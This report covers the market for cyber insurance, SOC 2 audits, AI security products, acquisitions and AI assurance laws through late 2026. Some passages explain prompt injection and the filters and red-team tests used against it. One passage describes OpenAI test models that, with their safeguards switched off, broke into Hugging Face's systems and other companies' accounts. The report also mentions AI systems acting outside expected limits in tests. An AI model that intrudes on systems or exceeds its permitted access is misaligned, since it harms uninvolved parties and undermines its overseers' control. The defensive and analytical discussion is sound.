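The market had started to steady by autumn 2026. *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that global cyber insurance prices fell 4 percent in the third quarter, the thirteenth fall in a row, but that American prices stopped falling. Insurers were looking more closely at ransomware, privacy, suppliers and the use of AI. Snape (2026) warns in *Cyber’s soft market is masking a coverage squeeze* that low prices may hide exclusions and lower limits for firms that depend on outside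 technology.

Terms could tighten again quickly, because ten companies provide about 87 percent of cyber reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy for themselves. Howden Re estimates that a loss comparable to a moderate hurricane year such as 2008 could be enough to cause this. Even then, insurers' rules would not apply to most small businesses, because only 10 to 20 percent of small and medium-sized firms have cyber insurance, according to estimates in Insurance Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026).

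### SOC 2 and the demands of large customers

Many small software companies face stricter security demands from their customers than from any insurer. A bank can be harmed by the mistakes of a supplier that handles its data, so its purchasing department asks for evidence of good security before signing a contract. In the United States that evidence is usually a SOC 2 report, a format that the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, introduced in 2011.

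An independent accounting firm examines the supplier's controls against the AICPA's criteria. The examination always covers security, and the supplier can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. For example, the auditor might check how soon the supplier closed the accounts of a sample of employees who left during that period. Insurers seldom test a small firm's answers that thoroughly.

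The criteria do not name products, but the supplier has to show how it meets them. MFA is an easy way to show control over logins, and EDR can serve as evidence of monitoring. A supplier that has never had a breach may buy both because a customer will not sign without the report.

Firms tend to favour projects that bring in revenue, and security tools become one when a customer requires them. In a hypothetical case, a supplier that spends $60,000 on tools and an audit to win a contract worth $300,000 a year can treat the spending as a cost of making the sale. One audit report can also satisfy many customers, which spares the supplier from answering a separate questionnaire for each.

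The demand for reports created a market for software that collects the evidence auditors need. Vanta, founded in 2018, sells a product that does this by connecting to a company's systems, and investors valued it at more than $4 billion in 2025. Its success shows that suppliers will spend money to prove their security when customers demand it, but it is harder to observe whether they become more secure.

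The supplier also chooses and pays its auditor, so it is tempted to find a lenient one, as Anderson saw with the Common Criteria. Even a genuine report covers only the systems the supplier puts in scope and the controls the auditor samples. Okta, which sells login and MFA services, had held SOC 2 reports for years when it disclosed in October 2023 that an intruder had used stolen credentials to enter its customer support system.

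## Products for securing AI systems, 2022 to 2026

Insurers and large customers wrote their login rules for human employees. Companies now give similar access to AI agents, programs in which a model plans a task and carries it out by reading files, sending messages or running code. Companies have also built models into customer service and software development, and their employees use outside chatbots with or without approval. Vendors have sold products to protect all of these uses since 2022 or slightly earlier.

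Vendors also use "AI security" for ordinary security products that use AI to find intruders. A company can buy these without using AI in the rest of its business, so rising sales of them are not evidence of demand for protecting AI systems.

### What the products do

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. If a company asks a model to summarise an e-mail that contains an instruction to forward the user's files, the model may obey it. This attack, called prompt injection, resembles the SQL injection used against websites. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no equally reliable way to separate the two.

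Vendors sell filters for AI systems. An input filter reads each request and any attached document before the model does, and blocks whatever looks like an attack. An output filter checks the model's answer for things that should not leave the company, such as customers' personal data. Many filters are themselves small models that score each text, and the system's owner chooses the score at which to block. A stricter setting stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests, much the same tradeoff as with a web application firewall. Attackers can reword a request endlessly, so a list of known attacks is less useful here than it is against viruses.

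Automated testing tools send thousands of hostile requests to the customer's own AI system and report which ones succeeded, much as AppScan did for websites. Some also scan downloaded model files for hidden malicious code. The results apply only to the version tested. A new model or a new connection to company data can make them out of date, which gives vendors a reason to sell repeated tests by subscription.

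Discovery tools detect "shadow AI", meaning AI services that employees use without approval. What they can detect depends on where they monitor activity. DNSFilter, for example, screens the address lookups that a computer makes before it connects to a website, so it can block a visit to a chatbot but cannot read what the employee typed. A tool inside the browser can read the text and stop someone from pasting in a customer list. Smart Industry's *AI ‘governance gap’ persists across industries as security incidents continue to rise* reports that nearly two thirds of organizations in a survey by Kiteworks, which sells data protection software, had found employees using unapproved AI tools with sensitive data.

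The newest products secure AI agents. Some give each agent its own identity and a short list of permissions, so that an agent that answers e-mail cannot delete a database. Others are gateways that all of an agent's requests to models and other software must pass through. The gateway records each request and can refuse it. A third kind monitors agents on employees' computers, where coding tools can read files and use saved passwords.

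One large product, Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS, now covers most of these functions. In the company's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Nikesh Arora said the product began by protecting models, then added identities for agents, software for tracing what agents do, protection for employees' computers and finally a gateway. The company roughly doubled what the product could do in just over nine months, and it bought several of the parts.

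### Which needs established vendors absorbed

A public catalogue listed 239 products for defending AI systems in 2026. It sorted them into eight classes by what they protect, and by the six functions in the current NIST framework, which adds governance to the five used in the ransomware study. Almost half of the products protect the data a model handles while running, such as prompts, retrieved documents and stored conversations. More than a quarter of the 48 combinations of class and function had no products.

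Established vendors moved first into areas similar to their existing business. Code written by AI can contain the same flaws as code written by people, so companies such as Snyk and Checkmarx, which already searched code for flaws, extended their tools to cover it. Data security firms extended theirs to cover training data. Wiz and Tenable scan the cloud systems that models run on. Start-ups have little to offer in these areas that a customer's current supplier cannot add.

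Start-ups had more opportunity where AI had created things with no close predecessor, such as prompts, agents' identities and the tools that agents call. Large vendors compete there too, often by buying start-ups, and more than one in ten products in the catalogue already belonged to a company that had been acquired. Mike Privette analysed three years of cybersecurity investment and found that AI security, including products that merely use AI, accounted for 9 percent of funding deals but only 3 percent of the money. The average AI security deal was thus about a third the size of the average cybersecurity deal, which fits his view that large vendors are absorbing the category as they absorbed cloud security.

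Buyers have the least choice after an incident in an AI system. Only nine of the 239 products help a customer respond, and only two help with recovery. The catalogue's editors searched for more and mostly found announcements, plans and ordinary recovery tools with an AI label. The gap is partly normal, because response and recovery depend more on people than on software in every branch of security. Still, a company whose agent has deleted records or sent confidential files to strangers will find few products to help. The catalogue counts products by what they are meant to do, so it does not show how well they work, even in the crowded areas.

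### First products and early purchases

Companies began selling protection for machine-learning models no later than 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Robust Intelligence, founded in 2019, sold software that tested models and screened the data going into them. In July 2022, HiddenLayer introduced a product for detecting attacks on models.

The chipmaker Nvidia released a free chatbot filter, NeMo Guardrails, in April 2023, and the Swiss start-up Lakera launched a paid one later that year. Sellers of chatbot filters thus faced free competition almost from the start, whereas Sanctum had sold its web application firewall for about three years before the free ModSecurity appeared.

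Large security companies began buying the start-ups in 2024. The table gives the month in which each buyer announced the purchase.

| Announced | Buyer | Start-up | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Testing and filters |
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Scanning and testing of models |
| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | Discovery of staff AI use, filters |
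| September 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | Discovery of staff AI use, filters |
| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | Filters and testing |
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Filters |
| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | Filters |
| November 2025 | Zscaler | SPLX | Testing |
| By June 2026 | Palo Alto Networks | Koi and Portkey | Agents on employees' computers; gateway |

F5, which makes load balancers, announced a price of $180 million for CalypsoAI. Cisco gave no price for Robust Intelligence, and Palo Alto Networks gave none when it announced the Protect AI deal. The press published estimates for several of the other acquisitions, but these are a weaker basis for comparison. Even the higher estimates were a small fraction of what Google agreed to pay for Wiz.

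All of these purchases came before the summer of 2026, when an AI security failure made general news. One earlier event that might qualify as a landmark incident came in May 2023, when Samsung banned generative AI tools from its devices after employees had pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. Newspapers around the world covered the story. But Cisco's purchase came more than a year later, and Samsung responded by forbidding the tools rather than buying protection for them.

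The buyers were more likely preparing for growth in AI use. In Prisma AIRS's largest sale in the quarter to April 2026, for example, a consulting firm signed a contract worth more than $20 million to protect a rapidly growing collection of AI applications and agents, after working with Palo Alto Networks for several months. AI laws and audits may have influenced some other buyers. The sequence resembles that in cloud security, where large vendors bought the early start-ups before the Capital One breach.

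### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face reported an intrusion by an AI agent of unknown origin on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. News outlets covered the acknowledgement the same day, including Axios in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The breach is the strongest candidate for a landmark incident in AI security.

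The harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, but OpenAI was the company that could have prevented the failure. This was an external cost, a term used for insecure home computers in 2000. OpenAI later reported that its models had also got into a small number of accounts at other companies.

OpenAI did bear some of the burden. It imposed strict controls on its research systems, which it said would slow its work, and brought in outside advisers, including CrowdStrike. It also asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. Clem Delangue, chief executive of the victim, Hugging Face, publicly praised OpenAI's cooperation rather than adding to the pressure.

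The incident gave ordinary companies little reason to buy most of the products in the table. OpenAI had its own safeguards but had left them off to measure what its models could do. A filter on Hugging Face's chatbots would not have helped, because the intruder came from outside. Hugging Face's security staff and their own AI agents detected and stopped it. The most relevant product is software that limits what an agent may do, which a company would buy to keep its own agents from breaking into other companies' systems. A manager more worried about being broken into could reasonably conclude that the company needed better ordinary security.

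### Sales before and after July 2026

A technology reseller and an investment bank analyst expected the intrusion to raise demand for security products. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Chris Cagnazzi of the reseller Presidio as saying that such events lead clients to decide "We have to do something now". An analyst at TD Cowen also predicted more demand. Both spoke the day after OpenAI's statement, before sales figures could be available, and Presidio earns money from clients' security projects.

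Palo Alto Networks has published the most useful numbers. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, it reported only "early traction" for Prisma AIRS. The later counts come from its investor calls, and the January figure is inferred from Arora's statement in June that the number had tripled.

| Quarter ended | Prisma AIRS customers |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | about 100 |
| April 2026 | more than 300 |
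| July 2026 | more than 800 |

The number of customers was growing quickly before the intrusion. It tripled in the quarter to April and rose by a factor of about 2.7 in the quarter to July. The later quarter added more customers, but only its last ten days came after OpenAI's statement. Sales staff try to close deals at the end of a quarter, so the news may have persuaded a few hesitant customers to sign, but it cannot have prompted purchases that took months to negotiate.

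In June, Arora expected the product to reach $100 million in annual recurring revenue within a couple of quarters. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), it reached that figure in one quarter. Demand may have sped up, or the June forecast may have been cautious.

Prisma AIRS was still a small business. Just over 800 customers paid a total of just over $100 million a year, or about $125,000 each on average. The typical customer probably paid much less, since one payments company had committed a high seven-figure sum. Palo Alto Networks (2026) reports more than 70,000 customers in total, so only about 1 percent had bought the product. The company also says that a single AI laboratory was paying it more than $200 million a year for software that monitors how the laboratory's computer systems are running, about twice what all Prisma AIRS customers paid together.

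August to October was the first full quarter after the intrusion. Palo Alto Networks had issued forecasts on 1 September. *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, gives the results. The headline figures cover the whole company and do not separate out AI security.

| Measure | Forecast, 1 September | Result |
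|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the quarter | $3.30 to $3.31 billion | $3.44 billion |
| Annual recurring revenue from newer products | $9.54 to $9.56 billion | $9.73 billion |
| Contracted future revenue | $20.8 to $20.9 billion | $21.0 billion |

All three results beat the forecasts, and Palo Alto Networks raised its full-year revenue forecast by almost $400 million, or 3 percent. The intrusion may not be the reason, because the company had also beaten every forecast in the two previous quarters. It described the amount by which it beat its recurring revenue forecast in the quarter to April as its largest ever. Companies usually choose forecasts they expect to beat. Palo Alto Networks also issued the forecasts for this quarter six weeks after the intrusion, so they already allowed for any change it had noticed by then.

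Palo Alto Networks' revenue grew 39 percent from a year earlier, compared with 16 percent in the same quarter of 2025, but much of the difference comes from acquisitions. The company had since bought CyberArk, which manages logins and permissions, and Chronosphere, which monitors computer systems. In the quarter to April, recurring revenue from newer products grew 60 percent including the two acquisitions and 28 percent without them. An acquisition also raised Zscaler's growth, but by less. Pulse 2.0's *Zscaler* reports that the company's recurring revenue grew 25 percent in its 2026 financial year, or 20 percent without the acquired business.

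Investors reacted more visibly than customers. Castellano (2026), in *7 Cybersecurity Stocks Riding the AI Security Boom*, reports that a fund of cybersecurity shares rose 10.7 percent between 11 and 18 September, in response to a series of reports and comments from Anthropic and OpenAI about AI systems that had acted outside expected limits in controlled tests. Castellano notes that the gains came before any of the seven vendors he compared had reported a surge in revenue from protecting AI agents. Similarly, McAfee's flotation after the Michelangelo virus scare raised far more money from investors than the scare appears to have added to sales.

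The seven companies did not benefit equally. By 23 September 2026, Fortinet's shares had risen 125 percent for the year and Palo Alto Networks' 114 percent, while shares in Rapid7, which investigates threats and finds weaknesses, had fallen 14 percent. General alarm about AI evidently did not raise the share price of every vendor that could claim to help.

### Fear of attackers who use AI

Arora told investors on 1 September that the summer had been a "wake-up call", and used the failures at AI laboratories to argue for Idira, his company's product for controlling identities and permissions. Idira is based on technology from CyberArk, which Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy for about $25 billion in July 2025, a year before the intrusion.

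In the same call he listed three developments that had changed the market in the previous six months: OpenClaw, an AI agent that works for long periods without supervision; Anthropic's Mythos models, which can find and exploit software flaws very quickly; and the spread of models that companies can download and adapt. He did not list the intrusion into Hugging Face.

Mythos creates a different worry from a misbehaving agent. A company that has never used AI can still suffer if an attacker uses a model to find holes in its systems. Such a company needs faster repairs and better monitoring of ordinary computers, not a chatbot filter. In June, before the intrusion, Arora said that more than 1,200 customers had asked to meet his company about this threat and that it had held 800 meetings in six weeks. Prisma AIRS had little more than 300 customers at the time. Asking for a meeting is much easier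 than signing a contract, but attackers with AI seem to have worried more customers than their own AI systems did.

Palo Alto Networks responded to Mythos with a service that uses advanced models to look for weaknesses in a customer's systems. In November, according to secwatch.observer, it agreed to pay $4.5 billion in shares for Applied Compute, which adapts and runs downloadable models. That is many times the price F5 paid for CalypsoAI, but Applied Compute builds AI and does not specialise in protecting it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palo Alto Networks Q1 2027* (2026), which covered that month's results, reported that Arora attributed the demand to an unprecedented threat environment.

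Security budgets cover both employees' use of AI and attacks that use AI. The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* reports that large companies significantly raised planned spending on systems that monitor how employees use AI, and on models that find software flaws. It attributes the changes to the threat of AI hacking. That threat is a good reason to buy models that find flaws, but a poor reason to monitor employees' chatbots, since doing so does little to stop an outside attacker. A board that fears AI hacking may approve a larger security budget, which the security chief then spends partly on something else.

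In October 2026, researchers working with OpenAI disclosed serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites, and companies hurried to install patches. Any increase in security spending between July and November may have been caused as much by such discoveries as by Hugging Face.

### What the surveys measured

The most quoted budget figure of the autumn comes from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm where De la Garza works. In *The New Security Agenda*, Zhang and Colby (2026) surveyed 100 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees, and 87 percent expected their security spending to increase. The main reasons were attackers' use of AI and the need to protect their own AI systems. The firm invests in security start-ups, so it has an interest in telling founders that customers have money to spend.

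The 87 percent covers all security spending, so it doesn't show how much will go to AI security products. The priorities in the survey are more informative. The 2026 priorities that respondents most often recalled were finding weaknesses and collecting security logs. All seven of the most popular priorities for 2027 involved AI, but the one most often ranked first was automating the security team's work, which is a use of AI for defence. Some respondents ranked protecting their own AI first. The comparison between the years relies on memory, which the events of the summer may have influenced.

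DNSFilter published its survey on 3 November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control*, reports that 74.5 percent of respondents had a larger security budget than a year earlier. When asked where the next dollar would go, 40.3 percent chose AI security and governance and 25.5 percent chose cloud security. Pogorelec gives no sample size. DNSFilter, which Geller (2026) identifies as a security vendor in *Companies spending more on cybersecurity but still struggling with AI oversight*, sells a tool for blocking AI services, so it gains if companies worry about unapproved AI use. The answers about the next dollar are also only intentions, and there is no earlier survey with the same question to show whether they changed after July.

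A third survey, DigiCert's *AI Trust Outlook* (2026), was released in July but conducted in May, two months before the intrusion, so it could not measure a reaction. Propeller Insights questioned 1,001 IT and security decision-makers in the United States, Britain and Australia. The survey is the source of the claim that nearly four in five organizations have had an AI security problem. In fact, 78 percent reported an AI-related incident or had identified a vulnerability, and a company that finds and repairs a weakness may have suffered no harm. DigiCert sells digital identities for machines, and its main recommendation is that every AI agent should have one.

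In the same survey, 57 percent of respondents already had a dedicated budget for securing AI before any AI security failure had become general news in 2026. This result is more useful for working out when demand began, although it does not cover how large the budgets were or whether the companies had spent them.

Other surveys from 2026 report very different rates of AI incidents. Of the results below, Sprinto's come from Business Today's *AI Governance Gap* (2026), Proofpoint's from a summary on stateofai.pages.dev, Kiteworks' from Petri's *80% of Organizations Reported AI or Cybersecurity Incidents in The Past Year*, Kroll's from its own report (2026), and AvePoint's from Mitchell's *Most firms hit by AI security incidents, study finds* (2026).

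| Sponsor | What the survey counted | Share of organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinto | A major AI-related incident in the past year | about 30% |
| Proofpoint | A suspicious or confirmed AI-related incident | 42% |
| Kiteworks | An AI-related security event in the past year, among users of AI | 64% |
| Kroll | An incident involving AI applications or models in two years | 76% |
| DigiCert | An AI-related incident, or a vulnerability found | 78% |
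| AvePoint | At least one AI-related incident in the past year | 88% |

Differences in definitions probably explain much of the range. Sprinto asked about major incidents and got the lowest figure, and Kroll's question covered two years. Kiteworks also published a figure of 80 percent, which is easy to confuse with DigiCert's but includes security incidents unrelated to AI. All six sponsors sell security or compliance products or advice, so they benefit from a high figure. The surveys support the conclusion that many companies have had some problem with AI, but they don't establish a precise rate.

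Proofpoint's figures are a poor guide to whether the products work. It found that 63 percent of organizations had AI security controls, and that half of those had still experienced an incident. The overall rate was 42 percent, which implies that only about 28 percent of organizations without controls reported one. Companies with controls probably use more AI and notice more of what goes wrong, and some may have bought the products after an incident, so the controls are unlikely to have caused the higher rate.

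In Kroll's survey, by contrast, 89 percent of organizations with very low security maturity had an AI incident, compared with 54 percent of those with very high maturity. The survey measured security maturity in general, so good staff and ordinary controls may explain the difference. Neither survey compares similar companies with and without a particular product.

Companies' accounts of their own control over AI also conflict. In DigiCert's survey, nearly half of organizations had given every AI agent a unique digital identity. But SecurityBrief US reports a survey of 300 decision-makers at companies with at least 1,000 employees, in which only 18 percent said their security team had formally listed and approved all such agents. An agent can have an identity without approval, so both results could be right, but it is hard to see how a company without a complete list of its agents can be sure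 that every one has an identity.

DNSFilter's network records don't rely on self-reporting. In August 2026 the company handled 3.4 billion requests to AI services from more than 43,000 North American organizations. Over two working days, 15.2 percent of the organizations connected to more than ten AI vendors, while 0.5 percent of survey respondents thought their employees used more than ten AI tools. The thirtyfold gap is only a rough measure of how much AI use managers miss, because the survey covered a different group and counted tools rather than vendors.

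The records also show that DNSFilter's customers blocked 0.75 percent of the requests. Some companies had surely decided to allow AI services, so their low rate was intentional. Others had paid for a tool that could block these services but had not set it to do so, just as some WAF owners left theirs in monitor mode.

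## Audits, certificates and insurance for AI, 2023 to 2026

### Why a developer would pay for evidence

A company that buys a filter or a gateway for its AI agents gets most of the protection itself. AI assurance, such as an outside audit of a model, mainly benefits customers deciding whether to rely on the model, regulators, and members of the public who might be harmed if it fails. The developer pays the auditor, gives up staff time and risks a bad result. The audit is worthwhile for the developer only if somebody rewards the evidence, for example with a contract, a lower insurance premium or permission to operate.

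Economists have argued since the early 1980s that the market can reward sellers for proving the quality of their products. Suppose three developers sell similar models. Fully informed customers would pay $90 million a year for the safest, $60 million for the next and $30 million for the least safe. Without evidence of which is safer, they pay each developer the average, $60 million. The safest developer therefore commissions an audit and earns $90 million. Customers will now pay the other two only $45 million each, so the middle developer also commissions an audit and earns $60 million. Customers can then infer that the remaining developer is the least safe.

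The argument weakens when audits are expensive. If each one costs $20 million, the safest developer still gains $10 million, but the middle one would spend $20 million to earn $15 million more, so it stays unaudited. The argument also assumes that customers notice who has no audit, understand the results and care about what the audit covers. A bank cares whether a model leaks its records, but it has little reason to pay extra for proof that the model won't help a stranger build a biological weapon. Left alone, the market should therefore produce more evidence about harm to customers than about harm to everybody else.

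### Evaluations and safety cases

Outside groups began testing frontier models, the most capable ones, before most of the laws and certificates existed. In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, a research group that later became METR tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and found it ineffective at this. METR, Apollo Research and government institutes in Britain and the United States have since tested models from several developers, often before release.

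The result of such a test depends heavily on how many attempts the testers get. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compiled developer-reported success rates for prompt injection against major models. The rates had been falling, but attackers allowed ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be only about 7 percent, so a developer could truthfully advertise that the same model resists 93 percent of single attempts.

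A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people. The writer splits the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on something a reader can check. For an AI model, the main claim might be that it won't meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer could argue from test results that the model lacks the knowledge, or concede that it may have the knowledge and argue that the safeguards are good enough.

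In 2025, developers could no longer use the first of those arguments for some models. Bengio and colleagues record that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all applied stronger safeguards to new models because their own testing could not rule out that the models would help with biological weapons. A case for releasing such a model has to rest on the safeguards, which are harder to test because attackers keep changing their methods. The developer also chooses which evidence goes into its case, so the document is most useful when someone else looks for flaws in it.

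Many developers have published something less demanding, a frontier safety framework, which describes the tests and safeguards they intend to use as models become more capable. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, and the number had more than doubled within the year. Outsiders need other evidence to know whether a developer follows its framework.

### Certificates and the British count

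The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets out how an organization should manage AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and how managers check that staff follow the procedures. A certification firm examines the organization, issues a three-year certificate and returns each year to check. Amazon's cloud division announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. The certificate shows that an organization has procedures for managing AI, but not that any particular model is safe.

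AIUC-1 is closer to a product test. The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up, introduced it for AI agents in July 2025. Testers attack the agent to look for failures such as leaked data or invented answers, and they repeat the tests at least every three months. The company links the certificate to insurance against losses the agent causes. Insurers lose money if a lenient certificate lets a bad agent through, so they have a reason to care about its quality that an ordinary certifier lacks. But the company also earns more when more agents qualify, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

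The British government has made the most detailed official attempt to measure the AI assurance sector. In November 2024 it estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain, employing about 12,600 people and adding £1.01 billion a year to the economy. Only 84 specialised in it. The others included consultancies and AI developers, for which assurance was a sideline, so the total depends on how much of their work counts as assurance. The government, which was trying to promote the sector at the time, thought it could reach £6.53 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 18 percent a year.

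Britain had no general law requiring AI audits, so some of this demand probably came from banks and hospitals, which must satisfy their own regulators, and from customers abroad. The estimate covers the sellers and includes little information about who buys or why.

### A proposal for auditing frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check frontier developers' safety and security claims. It recommends auditing the whole company, because a model can do harm before anyone outside has access to it, and because weak information security or poor management decisions can undo good work on the model. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

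The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. It calls the grades AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | How the auditor works | Status according to Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the developer and mainly assesses a particular system | The best of current practice, and a baseline for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the developer's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
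| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Takes still less for granted, and at AAL-4 can rule out significant deception by the developer | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues propose today's best practice as the minimum standard for assessments, which implies that most current ones fall short. They argue that the market has not fixed this partly because customers, investors and insurers cannot see how developers build and test their systems. They add that publishing more would only partly help, since some details should stay secret and others need an expert to interpret them. Most outside assessors work from public information. Those with deeper access usually have it through a private contract, and the developer can influence when they test, what they cover and whether others see the results.

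This is a worse version of the problem with SOC 2 reports, where the supplier also chooses and pays its auditor. The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardise contracts so that developers cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and make people wait before changing jobs between a developer and an audit firm. A non-profit body, modelled on the one Congress created for accountants in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, would oversee the auditors.

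Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. Customers used to annual SOC 2 reports would have to accept certificates that could expire at any time.

The paper was written partly by staff of METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, which would gain business if developers had to commission more audits, so its optimism about auditing should be treated with some care. This interest doesn't affect its description of how little outsiders can see, because developers could easily disprove that by granting more access.

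### Customers, courts and insurers

Brundage and colleagues' two recommendations for speeding up adoption are that governments write audits into their own purchasing rules and settle how insurance treats AI. Both would work through contracts, as the card networks' rules did. Brundage and colleagues do not conclude that only a law can create demand.

Some large customers already ask for evidence. In 2024, Microsoft began requiring ISO/IEC 42001 certification from some suppliers of AI systems for sensitive uses. But customers like Microsoft choose their requirements to protect themselves, which again favours evidence about leaks and errors.

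Courts have so far added modest pressure on companies to audit their AI systems. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal disagreed, but it awarded only about 800 Canadian dollars, far less than an audit typically costs.

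Insurance could make managers notice the risk of AI claims by putting a price on it. When an ordinary liability policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, the customer may be covered without paying for it, and the insurer never asks about the AI system. Insurers have started to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering them optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI. Some large insurers had already asked state regulators to approve their own exclusions.

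An exclusion gives a company a reason to buy separate AI cover, and the insurer selling it can ask for tests first. Sellers of such cover include the reinsurer Munich Re, which has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the start-up Armilla, which in 2025 began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI errors. But the company may instead go uninsured, as most small firms do against cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI. If insurers must cover it, they have to assess it, and if they may exclude it, developers at least know that they need something else.

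Insurance gives AI developers only a weak incentive to prevent the largest losses. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Illinois lawmakers define catastrophic property damage as more than $1 billion. A developer pays any losses above its policy limit until it runs out of money, and then the victims bear the rest. Insurers also worry that one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once, because thousands of customers rely on the same few models.

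### The law in December 2026

Several laws now place safety duties on AI developers, but most of them require disclosure rather than an independent check.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Applied since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Not required by the act itself |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Delayed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 | Developers assess most systems themselves |
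| EU AI Act, high-risk AI inside regulated products | Delayed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 | Required for some products |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
| US federal law | Drafts only | Proposed in a House draft |

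The European Union published its AI Act in July 2024. The Act banned a few practices from February 2025, and most of its other rules took effect on 2 August 2026. In mid-2026 lawmakers adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the dates for the rules on high-risk systems and added some prohibitions that have applied since 2 December 2026.

Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A developer that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the part of the act that the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working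 on the rest. ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of these standards, so early certification to it did not give a company a presumption of compliance with the act.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and requires developers to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties with a 72-hour reporting limit. Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump issued an executive order challenging state AI laws, as Alston & Bird note. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The state opened its registration website in November, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the mistaken impression that the law took effect when the website opened. On 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce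 the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Advocates had wanted both laws to require audits, but the final versions did not (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors. One sets criteria for recognising independent verification organizations. The other creates a state register of auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only those registered may carry out the audits the laws cover (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* overstates the laws in its title, since they regulate who may audit but don't require developers to hire an auditor.

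Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state laws and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the November elections made a federal standard more likely but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

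### What the Illinois audit will check

Illinois is the only state to require an audit. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The developer must give the auditor access to whatever material the audit reasonably requires, but can insist that the auditor read it on site and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

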